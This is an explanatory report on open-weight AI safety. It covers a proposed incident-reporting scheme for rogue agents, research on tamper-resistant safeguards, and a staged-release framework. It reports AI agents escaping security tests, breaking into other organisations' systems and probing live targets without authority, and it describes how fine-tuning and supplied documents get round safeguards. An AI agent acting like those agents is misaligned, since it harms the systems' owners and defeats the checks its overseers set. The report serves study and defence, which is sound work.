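Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance contribute open software, much of it for controlling AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model information and carries out its actions. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that security depends on this whole system, including the agent's permissions and the means of stopping it, and that the debate has focused too much on the model.

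InfoCom's Greek report *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) contains the fullest list of contributions. Nvidia's OpenShell limits what an agent can do and which resources it can use. Its Garak program scans language models for data leaks, prompt injection and ways around their safeguards. Amazon offers Cedar, a language for writing permissions that a company can verify. Cisco released two small Antares models that look for known kinds of weakness in code, and Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight filter for harmful content.

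Some of the Alliance's tools are optional safeguards with the same limits as Llama Guard. But a tool that finds flaws in a hospital's software protects the hospital whatever model the attacker uses, because the hospital decides whether to run it. Such tools offer protection that a chatbot filter can't, but only against attacks on computers.

Like the older AI Alliance, the Open Secure AI Alliance hasn't set a rule for releasing models. In its launch announcement, Nvidia says that openness should go with strong safeguards and "rigorous evaluation", but the Alliance's invitation to join mentions only contributing tools, working on shared standards and helping to shape guidance for governments.

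### How SAFE would work

The Alliance's most ambitious proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting accidents involving AI. Members including Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat drafted it, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on 4 August. It is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which people in aviation confidentially report mistakes so that others can learn from them.

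Developers, companies that deploy models, cloud providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part, with government agencies as observers. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authority to do so. They would also have to report certain near misses.

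The drafters were clearly thinking of the recent escapes from security tests. They write, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a member would have to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation.

Members would also keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its record of actions and the credentials it used. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it sees everything the agent does. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report these deadlines:

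| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

SAFE would then compare the reports and look for recurring failures. Suppose five companies report that an agent found an old password and used it to enter a supplier's system. SAFE could recommend passwords that expire quickly and publish a test that other companies could run to check whether their agents do the same. SAFE would treat open and closed models alike.

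IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a study by the security company Manifold of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. SAFE's 30-day deadline looks much faster, but the 30 days may start only when a company discovers the incident.

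Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes outside security practitioners who welcome the plan. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that when an agent misbehaves there is often no patch to issue, and he expects the most valuable reports to be about near misses. But companies have the least reason to file those reports, since nobody else may know that anything happened.

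The draft gives little protection to companies that file reports. Axios notes that it has no formal safe harbour, meaning a promise that a report won't expose the company to penalties. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a newsletter and so a weaker source, compares the draft with aviation reporting. Pilots report to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. SAFE has no regulator to make such a promise. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", and the Alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing threat information.

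A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't members. Cybersecurity Dive thought this made it unclear how much influence the guidelines would have. Both companies' models had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. SAFE's rules would therefore have bound Hugging Face, but not the developer responsible for the breach of its systems.

In September, the Alliance's website listed SAFE as a draft open for comment, and no final version appears to have been published since. In early November, specialists told IT Brew that the field still had no standard rules for disclosure.

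### What the breach supports

The breach supports the letter's claim that closed models aren't safe simply because they are closed. The attack came from a closed developer's own agents, and for several days the victim couldn't tell whose they were. It wasn't an isolated case. Infosecurity Magazine cites an early August report by AISI that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations.

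The case also shows that a security team can benefit from a capable model under its own control. Part of that benefit came from a fault that closed providers can fix, for instance by verifying the identity of security teams in advance and letting them submit attack code. *When guardrails go wrong*, a commentary on the case, argues that guardrails are still appropriate for clearly criminal requests. But there is good reason to keep an open model available, because even a closed model with perfect judgement would have required Hugging Face to send stolen credentials to another company during an attack.

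The breach does not support the letter's claim about safeguards. Nobody inspected GLM-5.2, found a weakness in its safeguards and repaired it. The model was useful because it did not refuse to read attack code, and an attacker can use it for the same reason.

A single successful defence can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, either. Hugging Face has skilled engineers, who closed the hole and replaced the affected credentials within days. Many organisations can't respond that quickly, which is why Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thought the case for open defence was overstated. The Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 exploited the same kind of delay.

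Some security specialists thought the argument about models missed the main lesson. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends measures that predate AI agents, such as isolating any system that runs outside code and using short-lived credentials with few privileges. These measures were the most likely to have limited the damage, and they don't depend on whether a model's weights are open. The paper also warns responders not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material, which supports Hugging Face's advice.

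### Why cyber defence does not settle biology

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders do much the same work, so a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender. A company can then copy the fix to a million machines almost for free. If both sides have the model, the defender at least has a chance of finding the flaw first.

Biology doesn't have this symmetry. A model might help scientists design a vaccine as quickly as it helped someone else design a virus, but the scientists would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to people. Publishing the weights would speed up the design work on both sides but do much less for this slow physical work, which only the defenders have to do. A defender who gets GLM-5.2 running in an afternoon can investigate a break-in that evening, but defenders against a pandemic couldn't respond that quickly.

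Amodei says he worries that a capable model *may* be able to do what his example describes, but he offers no evidence that one can. OpenAI's modified gpt-oss fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. Models have improved since then, but an attacker would also have to do physical work, and vaccines aren't the only defence against an outbreak.

He wants testing before release to settle such questions, and it could settle some of them. A developer can measure how much a modified model helps with the steps towards a biological weapon. But model tests alone can't determine whether defenders could keep up, because that also depends on laboratories, factories and hospitals.

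## Safeguards designed to survive modification

Defenders might need years to respond to a biological attack, so it matters a lot whether a hostile person can get a downloaded model to help with one. The filters and coalition tools don't prevent this, because that person can leave them out. Since 2024, several research teams have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards into the weights themselves, meaning safeguards that are hard to remove even for someone who has the weights.

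Someone with enough money can always train a dangerous model from scratch, so a tamper-resistant safeguard can at most make modification about as expensive as that. For a leading model, this would mean hundreds of millions of dollars. The $200 estimate for Llama 2 suggests that refusal training costs far less to remove.

Researchers have tried two main approaches. One is to train a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to undo with further training. The other is to keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it.

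### Training a model against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to harden a finished model is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) began with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and scrambled its internal response to hazardous text, so that it did badly on questions about dangerous subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning quickly reverses this kind of change, so TAR tries to make it last by simulating attacks on it during training.

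In each of 750 rounds, the training program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a batch of examples. The program measures how useful the attacked version has become and adjusts the original so that the next attack will achieve less. It looks for the weights that minimise this total:

total loss = λ_TR × average L_TR(model after a simulated attack) + λ_retain × L_retain(model before any attack)

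A loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce. The terms are:

- L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss. It is low when the attacked model is still as unsure as possible about what comes next in a hazardous text. The program averages it over several kinds of simulated attack.
- L_retain, the loss that preserves ordinary ability. One part of it rises when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text. The other rises when the model's internal activity on that text drifts away from what it was before this training.
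- λ_TR and λ_retain, two fixed numbers that set how much each loss counts.

For biology and cybersecurity, the researchers set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1. A change that lowered the tamper-resistance loss by 0.1 therefore lowered the total weighted loss if it raised the retain loss by less than 0.4. Without the retain loss, a developer could get perfect tamper resistance by replacing the weights with random noise.

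The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of a simulated attack, after which the attacker recovered. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the model eventually learned to disrupt the whole attack.

The researchers then tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent. FAR.AI used the same kind of questions to measure the safety gap.

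| Field | Hazardous knowledge, undefended model | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | Ordinary knowledge, undefended → with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These results were striking at the time. A rival method called RMU had also lowered the biology score to 31 per cent, but the same attacks raised it to 65 per cent, almost as high as an undefended model's score.

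However, TAR lowered scores on ordinary knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose customers compare models by their scores. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at blocking hazardous knowledge. After the attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against a TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent against ordinary Llama 3.

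An average over 26 attacks also overstates the protection, since a real attacker can try several and keep whichever works best. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of attack that its training hadn't included. They expected later work to fix this easily.

### What happened when other people tested it

Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues from Princeton and Google tested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They used only the kind of attack that each defence's creators had claimed it could resist. They found that small changes to the test procedure could make either defence far weaker than its creators had reported. In some cases, random variation between runs was enough to defeat a defence.

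The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But the test had no randomness, so it could only show what happened in one run. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, whereas the current version claims hundreds.

Qi and colleagues compare a safeguard to a burglar-resistant safe. Under one American rating, a safe must withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time. A developer who says that a model "resists tampering" has specified none of these, and anyone with the weights can choose their own tools and take as long as they like.

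They also found that a model can do badly on WMDP and still hold easily recoverable knowledge that it was supposed to have lost. This is a problem for nearly every result in this area, because they rely on WMDP or a similar test. The researchers allow that such defences may still make misuse harder in some cases, and that later versions could be better.

The pattern seems to be general. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a series of later evaluations and concluded that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps, often fewer. The paper left TAR out of its own comparison because it was expensive and hard to train reliably. It also cites two evaluations that found TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

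One likely reason is that these methods, like refusal training, leave the knowledge in the weights, where an attacker only has to uncover it. If so, it would be better if the model never learned it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of that idea. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and AISI published it in August 2025. They trained several language models from scratch on the same material, but for some of the models they first removed biology that might be relevant to weapons. They then tried to teach those models the biology that had been left out.

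Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to be cheap. The full version works in two stages:

1. A program looks in each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. If a document contains fewer than two of the terms, it goes straight into the training set. More than 90 per cent of documents pass at this point.
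2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The filter throws out any document that scores above a set threshold. The researchers trained this classifier on 198,184 examples, with experts labelling the biology.

The first stage is crude and also flags harmless documents that mention pathogens, such as a nurse's handbook. The second stage is meant to keep such documents from being removed. It added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

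Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. It trained on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one) of general material, followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text. The researchers compared two strengths of filter:

| Version | Share of documents removed, main training | Share removed, final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter: blocklist only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
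| Weak filter: blocklist, with the classifier added in the final phase | 8.42% | 4.96% |

In the final phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had caught, so the strong filter evidently removed a good deal of harmless science. The researchers deliberately filtered this broadly to miss as little hazardous text as possible. They gave the filtered models extra passes over the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

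The filtered models had little knowledge of the hazardous biology, and they substantially resisted learning it during as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. This was more than ten times as much training as the team's best defences for finished models could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, whereas TAR had lowered scores by more than ten points.

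Anthropic also reports an experiment in which it filtered the training data with a classifier and trained new models on the rest. The models knew less harmful material but were otherwise as capable as before.

The word "unrelated" matters, however, because a filter that removes virology also makes the model worse for virologists. A developer that publishes only a filtered model has decided that virologists can do without that knowledge.

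### How much protection that is

The longest attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion on which each model was trained, so it would require a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the attack's 10,000 steps cost around $200. The filtered models were still resisting at that point, so this is not the price of defeating the filter, but the evidence covers only attacks up to about that cost. By contrast, OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss.

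Larger models cost more to modify. If the cost of each step rose in proportion to model size and nothing else changed, the same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $20,000. The number of steps might also change with size, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of this.

Besides money, teaching a filtered model a subject takes a large supply of good text about it, unlike removing refusals. The attacker also needs some expertise to tell good text from bad. For a novice, these requirements could be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

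O'Brien and colleagues found that putting the missing information in the prompt is an easier way around the filter. A filtered model lacks the hazardous facts, but it can use them if a search tool or the user supplies a document that contains them. Filtering is therefore useful only for knowledge that is hard to find, because a model connected to the web can look up the rest.

The team tried to cover this gap by adding circuit breaking, a defence for finished models that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. The two defences complemented each other, since filtering resisted further training while circuit breaking made it harder to use supplied documents. But no combination the team tested survived an attacker who used both further training and supplied documents.

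It is also unclear how thorough a filter has to be. Halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss seems to have achieved little, but Deep Ignorance removed everything that its blocklist caught. Perhaps a filter does little until it has removed nearly all of a subject, or a more capable model can work out what is missing from the rest of biology. Deep Ignorance can't settle this because its models never had much dangerous ability. They were small, and the researchers stopped training when the models reached 50 per cent on WMDP's biology questions.

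### Does missing information guarantee resistance?

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the theory behind data filtering and its best-known result. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* argues that confirming that a released model contains no information about a hazardous subject does not show that an attacker would need many steps to teach it that subject. Domenic Rosati, the lead author, had earlier led the work on RepNoise, a defence that failed.

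The argument depends on the fact that different sets of weights can produce the same behavior but respond differently to the same adjustment. As a simple example, suppose a model multiplies two weights. It gives 12 whether the weights are 2 and 6 or 3 and 4, and both versions contain the same information. But if training raises the second weight by one, the first version gives 14 and the second gives 15.

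The choice among such equivalent versions is called a model's parameterisation. A large model has a great many of them, and anyone who holds the weights can switch from one to another. A guarantee that depends only on the information in the model has to be the same for all of them, so it can't promise more than the weakest version delivers:

guaranteed number of steps ≤ number of steps needed for the fastest equivalent version

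A developer therefore gains nothing by publishing a version that learns slowly, since an attacker can convert it into one that learns fast.

Rosati and colleagues also show the reverse, that a model can retain information about harmful data that barely affects its behaviour. In one of their examples, a model consists of a single number that starts at zero. It is trained on one harmful example, labelled +1 or −1, and then on safe examples that pull the number back towards zero. With a step size of 0.1, the harmful example moves the number to 0.1 or −0.1, and each safe example multiplies it by 0.9. After 20 safe examples, it is about 0.012 or −0.012. The model now behaves almost as though it had never been trained on the harmful example, but the sign of the number still gives the label exactly.

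Their most extreme construction has no information about the subject and still recovers in one step, because the model can have useful general features beneath the part that has been emptied. Something similar could apply to a filtered language model. The filter removes some documents, but the model still learns chemistry, genetics and how to reason about experiments, all of which help it learn what was removed.

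For the practical part of the paper, the team took the Deep Ignorance models, which O'Brien and colleagues had published for other researchers to study. They fine-tuned them on WMDP's biology questions and kept some of the questions back to see what the models had really learned. Then they repeated this with equivalent versions of the same models, which take very little computing to produce:

| Model | Median steps to first reach 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, unseen questions |
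|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original version | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original version | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster-learning version | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower-learning version | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The original filtered model learned more slowly than the original unfiltered one, as Deep Ignorance would predict. The faster-learning version of the filtered model caught up on the training questions. The slower-learning version of the unfiltered model did worse than the filtered one, although its training data had included all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier results are "simply artifacts" of parameterisation and that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

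The experiment doesn't quite support that. On unseen questions, which better test whether a model has learned the subject, the faster-learning filtered model scored 54 per cent and the original unfiltered model scored 60, narrowing the gap from about 15 points to 6. With only three runs of each, and scores that varied by several points between runs, the remaining gap could be real or noise. The comparison also used a faster-learning version of only the filtered model, although an attacker could speed up learning in both.

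The attacks were also quite different. Rosati and colleagues used 293 steps on test questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used up to 10,000 steps on a large body of text. The newer paper limits its conclusion to its own runs and budget, which is a much narrower claim than that the earlier results were artifacts.

The paper's theoretical argument is harder to dispute, but it rules out only a guarantee, and *Deep Ignorance* claims only that filtering is a "promising layer of defense". Filtered models could still usually be harder to misuse. The paper does establish that nobody should measure tamper resistance on only one version of a model. A developer that wants to claim tamper resistance must let testers look for the version that is easiest to attack, just as a worst-case test must look for the most dangerous modification.

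### Parts that a developer can withhold

Filtering forces a developer to choose between a model that knows virology and one that doesn't, because training a leading model twice is prohibitively expensive. The modular training that Dario Amodei mentioned in his reply to the July letter is meant to avoid this choice.

AE Studio, a software and AI research company, developed the method with researchers at Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call it GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM adds small blocks of extra neurons throughout a model before training starts, with one set for each hazardous field. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and its virology block to predict the text. The training program then updates the virology block more often than the general weights, and sometimes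 doesn't update the general weights at all, so the knowledge collects in the block.

While the model trains on ordinary text, the program occasionally switches on one of the blocks at random, so the model learns to work with or without them. After training, the developer can delete the virology block and publish the rest, and could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories.

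To measure what a model has lost, the researchers ask how far through its training an ordinary model was when it performed equally well. A score of 1 means the model is as good as a fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is as good as one halfway through. They tested GRAM in three settings:

- A tiny model trained on two million children's stories, with removable blocks for four topics, such as aliens. With a block deleted, it did about as badly on that topic as a model that had never seen those stories.
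- Models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a block worked nearly as well as filtering, and the loss largely held when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. A method that erased knowledge from a finished model gave almost all of it back.
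- Seven models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and larger models lost relatively more of the removed subject and recovered less of it.

The last result is encouraging because FAR.AI found that removing refusals from larger models exposes more dangerous knowledge. But the scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, and a hostile user cares about that absolute ability.

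GRAM also worked better than filtering when some documents weren't labelled by subject, as is the case in real training sets. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the text, unlabelled virology passed through the filter and the model learned it in its general weights. GRAM kept all its blocks switched on for unlabelled text, and the relevant block still absorbed much of what the model learned from it. For a developer with billions of documents to sort, this tolerance of missing labels may matter more than the saving in computing.

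That saving depends on how many versions the developer wants. With four removable blocks, one training run can produce 16 versions. In the main comparison, GRAM replaced five filtered models at a fifth of the cost. But a company that wants only one restricted model could filter the data and train once. GRAM is more attractive to a company such as Meta, which sells access to some models and publishes others.

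In an August press release, AE Studio (2026) goes further than the research. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, says that a model "can't be jailbroken into revealing dangerous knowledge" that its weights don't contain. This is true, but Deep Ignorance showed that a model can still use dangerous knowledge that somebody gives it. The company also says that the model keeps all its other abilities. Roland and colleagues are more careful, calling the work preliminary and listing as an open question how to turn a GRAM model into one that follows instructions, which is what nearly every user wants.

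GRAM is meant to resist retraining as well as a filtered model does, so if filtering's advantage depends on parameterisation, GRAM's could too. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question on the forum LessWrong, raises the longer-term worry that future models might work out the missing knowledge for themselves. Whether its developer had deleted a block or filtered its data, a model that understood general biology very well and could keep learning might make up for the loss before long.

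### The Base Labs programme

This research requires building models, attacking them and comparing the results, and small teams have done most of it so far. In September 2026, Base Labs, Hugging Face and Goodfire announced a joint programme on the safety of open-weight models. Base Labs is the research arm of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

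According to TecnoAndroid's *AI*, an Italian press report, the partners plan to develop and publish methods for training open-weight models safely, evaluating them and monitoring them after release. The report says Hugging Face hosts more than 6,000 uncensored models and suggests that developers have relied too heavily on protections added at the end. The Deep Ignorance work supports the same conclusion, and Hugging Face is well placed to act on it because it can see which altered models people publish.

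Monitoring is the part that is hardest to picture, since Hugging Face can't see the copies that people keep at home.

It is too early to judge the programme by results. Base Labs' *Our research agenda*, written before the announcement, promises a "safety stack" for open models, but mainly to address businesses' worries. Base Labs wants to find hidden trigger words and censorship in the models, and to bring their values closer to those of "American open-source". This would help a company that is nervous about deploying a Chinese model, but it wouldn't do much about someone who downloads a model with hostile intent. The joint programme will therefore need a wider scope than the agenda to answer the critics.

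In *A note from the lab*, Base Labs also commits to publishing "without exception". Openness would help other teams catch the sort of testing mistakes that Qi and colleagues found. But a full account of how a safeguard fails may also help attackers, as OpenAI feared with gpt-oss. The partners will have to decide what to do when they find a weakness in a model that people have already downloaded.

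### Use in released models

Very little of this work has reached the models people actually download. TAR's creators published altered copies of a small Llama model for research. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It doesn't publish the weights of those models in any case.

Developers have gone further in adopting data filtering, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss and Meta used for Muse Spark. But Muse Spark was a closed model, so its filtering never had to withstand modification by someone with the weights. It is unclear whether the extra safety training Meta gave Muse Spark Open resembled TAR or was more of the usual kind. Muse Spark Open is about a hundred times as large as the largest model in the TAR, Deep Ignorance or GRAM experiments.

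OpenAI had a good opportunity with gpt-oss to test how well filtering works in a leading open-weight model. But its worst-case test didn't include an attempt to put the filtered material back, so the results provide little evidence of how hard that would be for an attacker.

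## Staged release, hosting rules and the Z.AI and Concordia framework

Nobody has yet shown that safeguards built into a leading model's weights can withstand a determined attacker, so a developer's strongest control is deciding whether to publish the weights. Several developers have written down how they make that decision. The most detailed account is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2026 by Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

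The framework covers only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous field, so it wouldn't apply to a university's small translation model. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab, which relied on the developer being able to check customers' identities, restrict the model's inputs and outputs, and monitor how people deploy it. Z.ai and Concordia replace the steps that stop working once the weights are public.

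### Four dimensions of risk

The earlier framework sets "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. To decide how much margin of safety an open model needs, Z.ai and Concordia look at four dimensions:

- Deployment environment means where people run the model and under what rules. An open model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a hobbyist's bedroom, and its developer can't know which.
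- Threat source means whoever or whatever could cause harm. The attackers range from ordinary users, who rely on tricks that others have published, to organisations with as much money and computing power as the developer.
- Enabling capability means what the model can do. For an open model, this is whatever a well-resourced attacker could get out of it with further training.
- Societal resilience means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by patching software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

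The danger a release creates depends on environment, threat and capability together. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what a society is resilient enough to absorb.

Different kinds of attacker can also help one another. Few people could retrain a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, but those few can pass altered copies on to the rest. A risk can therefore be serious even if most users lack the skill to modify the model.

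Resilience is the hardest dimension to use. A model might be acceptable in a country that repairs its software within days but not in one that takes months. Weights published in one country are soon available everywhere, so a developer would presumably have to consider the least prepared countries. Z.ai and Concordia don't say which society's resilience a developer should measure. They also recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each dimension, which gives a developer that wants to publish a good deal of room to justify doing so.

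### Why open models get lower thresholds

Z.ai and Concordia think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A closed provider's filters and account monitoring reduce some of the risk, while an open release gives every kind of attacker access to the model at once.

Suppose, for example, that a closed model can complete 40 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks and its provider's controls stop nine attempts in ten, so that about 4 per cent of attempts succeed. An open model without working safeguards would be equally safe only if it could complete no more than 4 per cent of the tasks, or even fewer if openness attracted more attackers.

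The framework gives no such figures, so a developer that accepts the principle still has to choose its own. Z.ai and Concordia also say thresholds for open models could rise over time if outsiders prove good at finding and fixing threats.

Z.AI and Concordia write that anyone with the weights can "trivially disable or bypass" add-on filters such as Llama Guard, although these filters still prevent accidents, deter unskilled users and give deployers something to build on. They think much more highly of filtering the training data, but warn against relying on it alone. Critics have said much the same since 2023, and the view carries some weight coming from a company that publishes its best models.

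The framework does not analyse loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Z.ai and Concordia say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and promise to analyse it if such evidence appears. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) similarly says that loss of control may be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including internal use.

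The breach of Hugging Face by a closed developer's agents fits that view. But the likelihood of a failure is separate from how easily someone can stop it, and nobody can switch off every copy of an open model the way a company can switch off a closed one. Z.ai and Concordia keep the earlier framework's red lines for loss of control, so in principle a model that crossed one would still be held back.

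### Green, yellow and red

After the analysis, the developer puts its model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously retrained copies | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted users, or keep the model on its own servers while it decides about the weights |
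| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The condition for green is demanding because the developer must consider what hostile people will do to the model. Passing an ordinary safety test isn't enough.

Vetting and monitoring end when the developer publishes the weights, so a staged release of a yellow-zone model makes sense as a path to public download only if the model has become green by then. Because waiting doesn't change the model itself, the developer would have to make it safer, discover that it was less dangerous than feared, or give defenders enough time to prepare. The framework doesn't specify which of these would justify publishing the weights.

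Developers could instead let only approved users download the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest something similar for future models, with access limited to verified users and approved purposes. This would suit a hospital that wants to keep patients' data on its own machines. But every approved user would have to keep the weights secure, since a single leaked copy would make them openly available.

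If a developer decides after publication that its model belongs in the red zone, the framework can only recommend "ecosystem-level responses", which in practice means helping others deal with the model's risks.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai and Concordia's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

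In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, so the company would have expected the ability to improve, even if it was surprised by how much.

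GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so all of the improvement came from further training. The model card reports these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
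| ExploitGym: tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The release of GLM-5.3 added little to open-weight models' ability to find flaws, since DeepSeek's latest model had already scored 83.3 per cent, but it added more to their ability to turn flaws into attacks. GLM-5.3 solved 15 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks, compared with 4.5 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 8 per cent for Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. It was about half as successful as the best closed models, but people can't download those. These are Z.ai's own figures, mostly from single runs.

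According to Z.ai and Concordia's framework, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then came wider access and an API (which lets other companies' software use the model), and finally the weights. The early stages may have been less restrictive than this suggests. In *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3*, van Weelie (2026) writes that customers of Z.ai's coding subscription could use the model from the day of the announcement, though there was no public API yet.

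If so, the public could use the model during the delay but could not download its weights. The delay would still have some value, because Z.ai could monitor its subscribers and close their accounts.

### What two weeks allowed

eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai wanted the time for safety evaluations and "security hardening". Z.ai also used the announcement to help defenders. It opened a website for disclosing vulnerabilities and said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan the public code of open-source projects for bugs.

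These efforts could prevent real attacks. But the number of flaws fixed before the weights came out would be a better measure of the delay's value than the 2,400 found, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. GLM-5.3's later attacks on Firefox exploited slow updates. Two weeks is also short compared with the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in July, so defenders with access to the best closed models had already had most of their preparation time.

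The effect of the evaluations is even less clear. The model card includes scores from 16 benchmarks but no results from the safety evaluation, and no indication of whether Z.ai changed the model in response. Before the evaluations were finished, Z.ai had also announced how long the delay would be. It could have extended the delay if its partners had found something alarming, but it never said what would have made it do so.

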